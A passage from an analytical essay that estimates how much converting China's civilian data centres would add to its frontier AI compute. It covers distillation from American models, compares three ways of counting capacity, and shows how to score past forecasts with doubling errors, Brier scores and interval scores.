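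A converted data centre can't supply everything Chinese laboratories lack. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese AI models, found that much of China's apparent progress relies on capabilities extracted from American models, usually by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. American lawmakers who want tougher controls have reason to stress this, but restricting distillation does seem to slow Chinese developers. A person familiar with Z.AI's plans told The Business Times that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay its next flagship, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. A laboratory with more chips could replace some of those answers by having its own model attempt problems and learn from its successes, but this would take more compute and time.

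Gan's model probably understates the value of compute in one respect, because it assumes that learning from the leader takes no compute. In practice, a laboratory has to run experiments and train a model to use what it learns. Moonshot's expectation that its releases would take twice as long without overseas chips also suggests that the model understates compute's value. If China fully converted its civilian capacity, the most reasonable central guess seems to be a gain of a few months within a year or so, with a small chance of a much larger gain.

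The gain would also arrive late, partly because of the test runs that Berg and Ho describe. If the conversion takes six months and a laboratory like Moonshot then needs its usual six months to prepare a major release, the first model to benefit fully would appear about a year after the order. At the recent pace, the American frontier would rise by about 14 points in that year.

### The three views as settings

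Each of the three views about convertible capacity corresponds to a choice of settings in the formula.

| View | Settings | Result for China, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Count all civilian capacity | Everything released at full efficiency, no limit, switch assumed | 1,810,000 |
| Count only commitments | Probability of a switch set to zero | 128,000 |
| Follow the scarcest input | Limit set by two linked sites, for one pretraining run | 160,000 |
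| Worked example | Half released, efficiencies of 0.4 to 0.8 | 590,000, with a stated probability |

Few analysts would defend the extremes, but writing them down shows where two people disagree. Someone who expects 1.8 million and someone who expects 128,000 may have the same view of the hardware and differ only about whether Beijing would order the conversion. A better estimate of chip yields would not settle that disagreement, whereas testing some Chinese chips could settle much of a dispute about efficiency.

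Longer forecasts that use the scarcest-input view should raise L over time, because rivals redesign products, smuggle parts and build new sites. Huawei, for example, redesigned half of its 2026 chips to use ordinary memory.

### Scoring past forecasts

A forecaster can tune these settings by checking old forecasts against what happened. For quantities, a useful measure of error is the number of doublings between the forecast and the outcome. A forecast of half or twice the true figure is off by one doubling, so overestimates and underestimates by the same factor count equally.

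| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| German tanks a month, August 1942, accepted estimate | 1,550 | 342 | 2.2 too high |
| The same, from serial numbers | 327 | 342 | 0.1 too low |
| Soviet heavy bombers in 1960, forecast of January 1957 | 800 | Under 200 | At least 2 too high |
| Huawei AI chips in 2025, US Commerce Department | 200,000 | About 800,000 | 2 too low |
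| The same, McGuire's middle case | 400,000 | About 800,000 | 1 too low |
| Huawei AI chips in 2026, SemiAnalysis's ceiling without more foreign memory | 1,000,000 | About 1,500,000 | 0.6 too low |

The forecasts that relied on what a rival could or should be making were too high, and should have used a lower probability of a switch or a smaller share released. Those that relied on the rival's known supplies were too low, and should have used a higher limit. Six forecasts about three rivals are far too few to show how large these corrections should be, and the 2026 outcome is still an estimate.

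Probabilities need a different score, the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a switch a 10 percent chance scores 0.01 in a year without one and 0.81 in a year with one. A forecaster who always says zero scores 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. If switches really happen one year in ten, the first forecaster averages 0.09 and the second 0.10. It would take about 140 forecasts to tell a difference that small from luck.

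No single rival will supply that many cases, so forecasters should include companies as well as states. They should also define conversion in advance. For example, they might count a case when an owner moves at least a quarter of its civilian chips to frontier AI within twelve months. On Epoch AI's figures, Meta's 2025 shift probably wouldn't have qualified by the end of that year, because Meta had moved only a few percent of its own chips.

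Forecasts of capability can be scored sooner. scaling01 gave 90 percent intervals for the date when each Chinese laboratory would match Mythos Preview's estimated index score of 161. Moonshot's interval runs 107 days, from 7 November 2026 to 22 February 2027, and Z.AI's runs 179 days, from 24 October 2026 to 21 April 2027. A standard score for a 90 percent interval, where lower is better, is its width plus 20 times the number of days by which the outcome falls outside it. If both laboratories reached 161 on 1 April 2027, Z.AI's interval would contain the date and score 179, while Moonshot's would miss by 38 days and score 867.

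These dates could also help test the step from compute to capability, because the American rule on rented chips took effect during both intervals. If both laboratories arrive on time with much less overseas compute, extra chips from a switch probably add less capability than Moonshot's expectations imply. A late arrival would be harder to interpret, because American companies were tightening their safeguards against distillation in the same months.
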